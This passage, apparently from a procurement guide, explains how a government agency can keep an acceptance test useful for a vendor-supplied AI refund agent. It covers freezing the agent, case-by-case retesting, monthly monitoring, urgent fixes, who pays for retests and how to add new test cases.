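Freezing the agent costs the least and keeps the acceptance test useful the longest, but only the product stays the same. If the agency changes a refund rule, a frozen agent will go on applying the old one.

When the agency retests, it should compare the old and new versions case by case, as it would after a fix. Suppose both score 192. The old version failed eight cases, and the new one fails two of those and six that the old version passed. If all six involve closed bank accounts, the agency has a problem that the score doesn't show.

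Of the three methods, only monitoring can detect a change the vendor didn't mention or didn't know about. Checking 200 random requests a month takes about 33 hours, at ten minutes each. If the agency investigates whenever clerks find 11 or more errors, an agent that is 97% accurate will cause a false alarm in about 4% of months. An agent that has dropped to 92% will trigger an investigation in 93% of months. By then it may have handled 2,000 requests and made about 100 more errors than it would have before the drop, so monitoring can't replace a test before release.

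The best arrangement is probably to freeze the agent between releases, retest it before any important change and monitor it throughout. The size of the test can depend on the change. A new model calls for the full suite with new hidden cases. For a small edit to the agent's instructions, the agency could run only the cases on forbidden actions and those most related to the edit. A correction to the layout of a letter may need no test.

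An urgent security fix shouldn't have to wait two weeks for clerks to grade letters. The contract can let the vendor install the fix immediately, provided the vendor tells the agency the same day, keeps the previous version available and has the new one tested within 15 days. If the new version fails the test, the vendor can combine the fix with the old model and instructions.

### Who pays, and when the suite needs new cases

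The party that causes a change should generally pay for testing it. If the vendor switches to a cheaper model, it should pay for the retest because it gets the savings. The vendor should also pay when a supplier retires a model, because the vendor chose the supplier and can allow for retirements in its price. If the agency rewrites its refund rules, the agency should pay.

This can discourage useful updates. A vendor that owes $5,000 for every retest may put off an improvement that would save the agency $20,000 a year and earn the vendor nothing. The agency could include two retests a year in the price, so that the vendor pays only for additional ones. The agency should pay for routine monitoring, since it would want to check a sample of refunds anyway. If the clerks' findings trigger a full retest and the agent fails it, the vendor should pay for that retest.

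The suite will also need new cases over time. The agency should add some when it changes a rule, gives the agent a new tool or finds a kind of error in real use that the suite missed. It should also replace any case the vendor has seen. At least once a year, it should count its requests by type and adjust the mix of cases if, say, Spanish requests have grown from 10% to 25% of the total.

But new cases can make the test harder, and the vendor never agreed to a harder test. The contract can let the agency freely add new examples of the existing rules, in the agreed proportions, but require a change to the contract, and perhaps to the price, before it adds cases for new rules. Running the accepted version on the new cases first shows how much harder they are. If that version scored 194 on the old suite and scores 187 on the new one, the agency shouldn't reject its successor for scoring 188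 on the new suite until the parties have worked out whether the agent or the test caused the drop.
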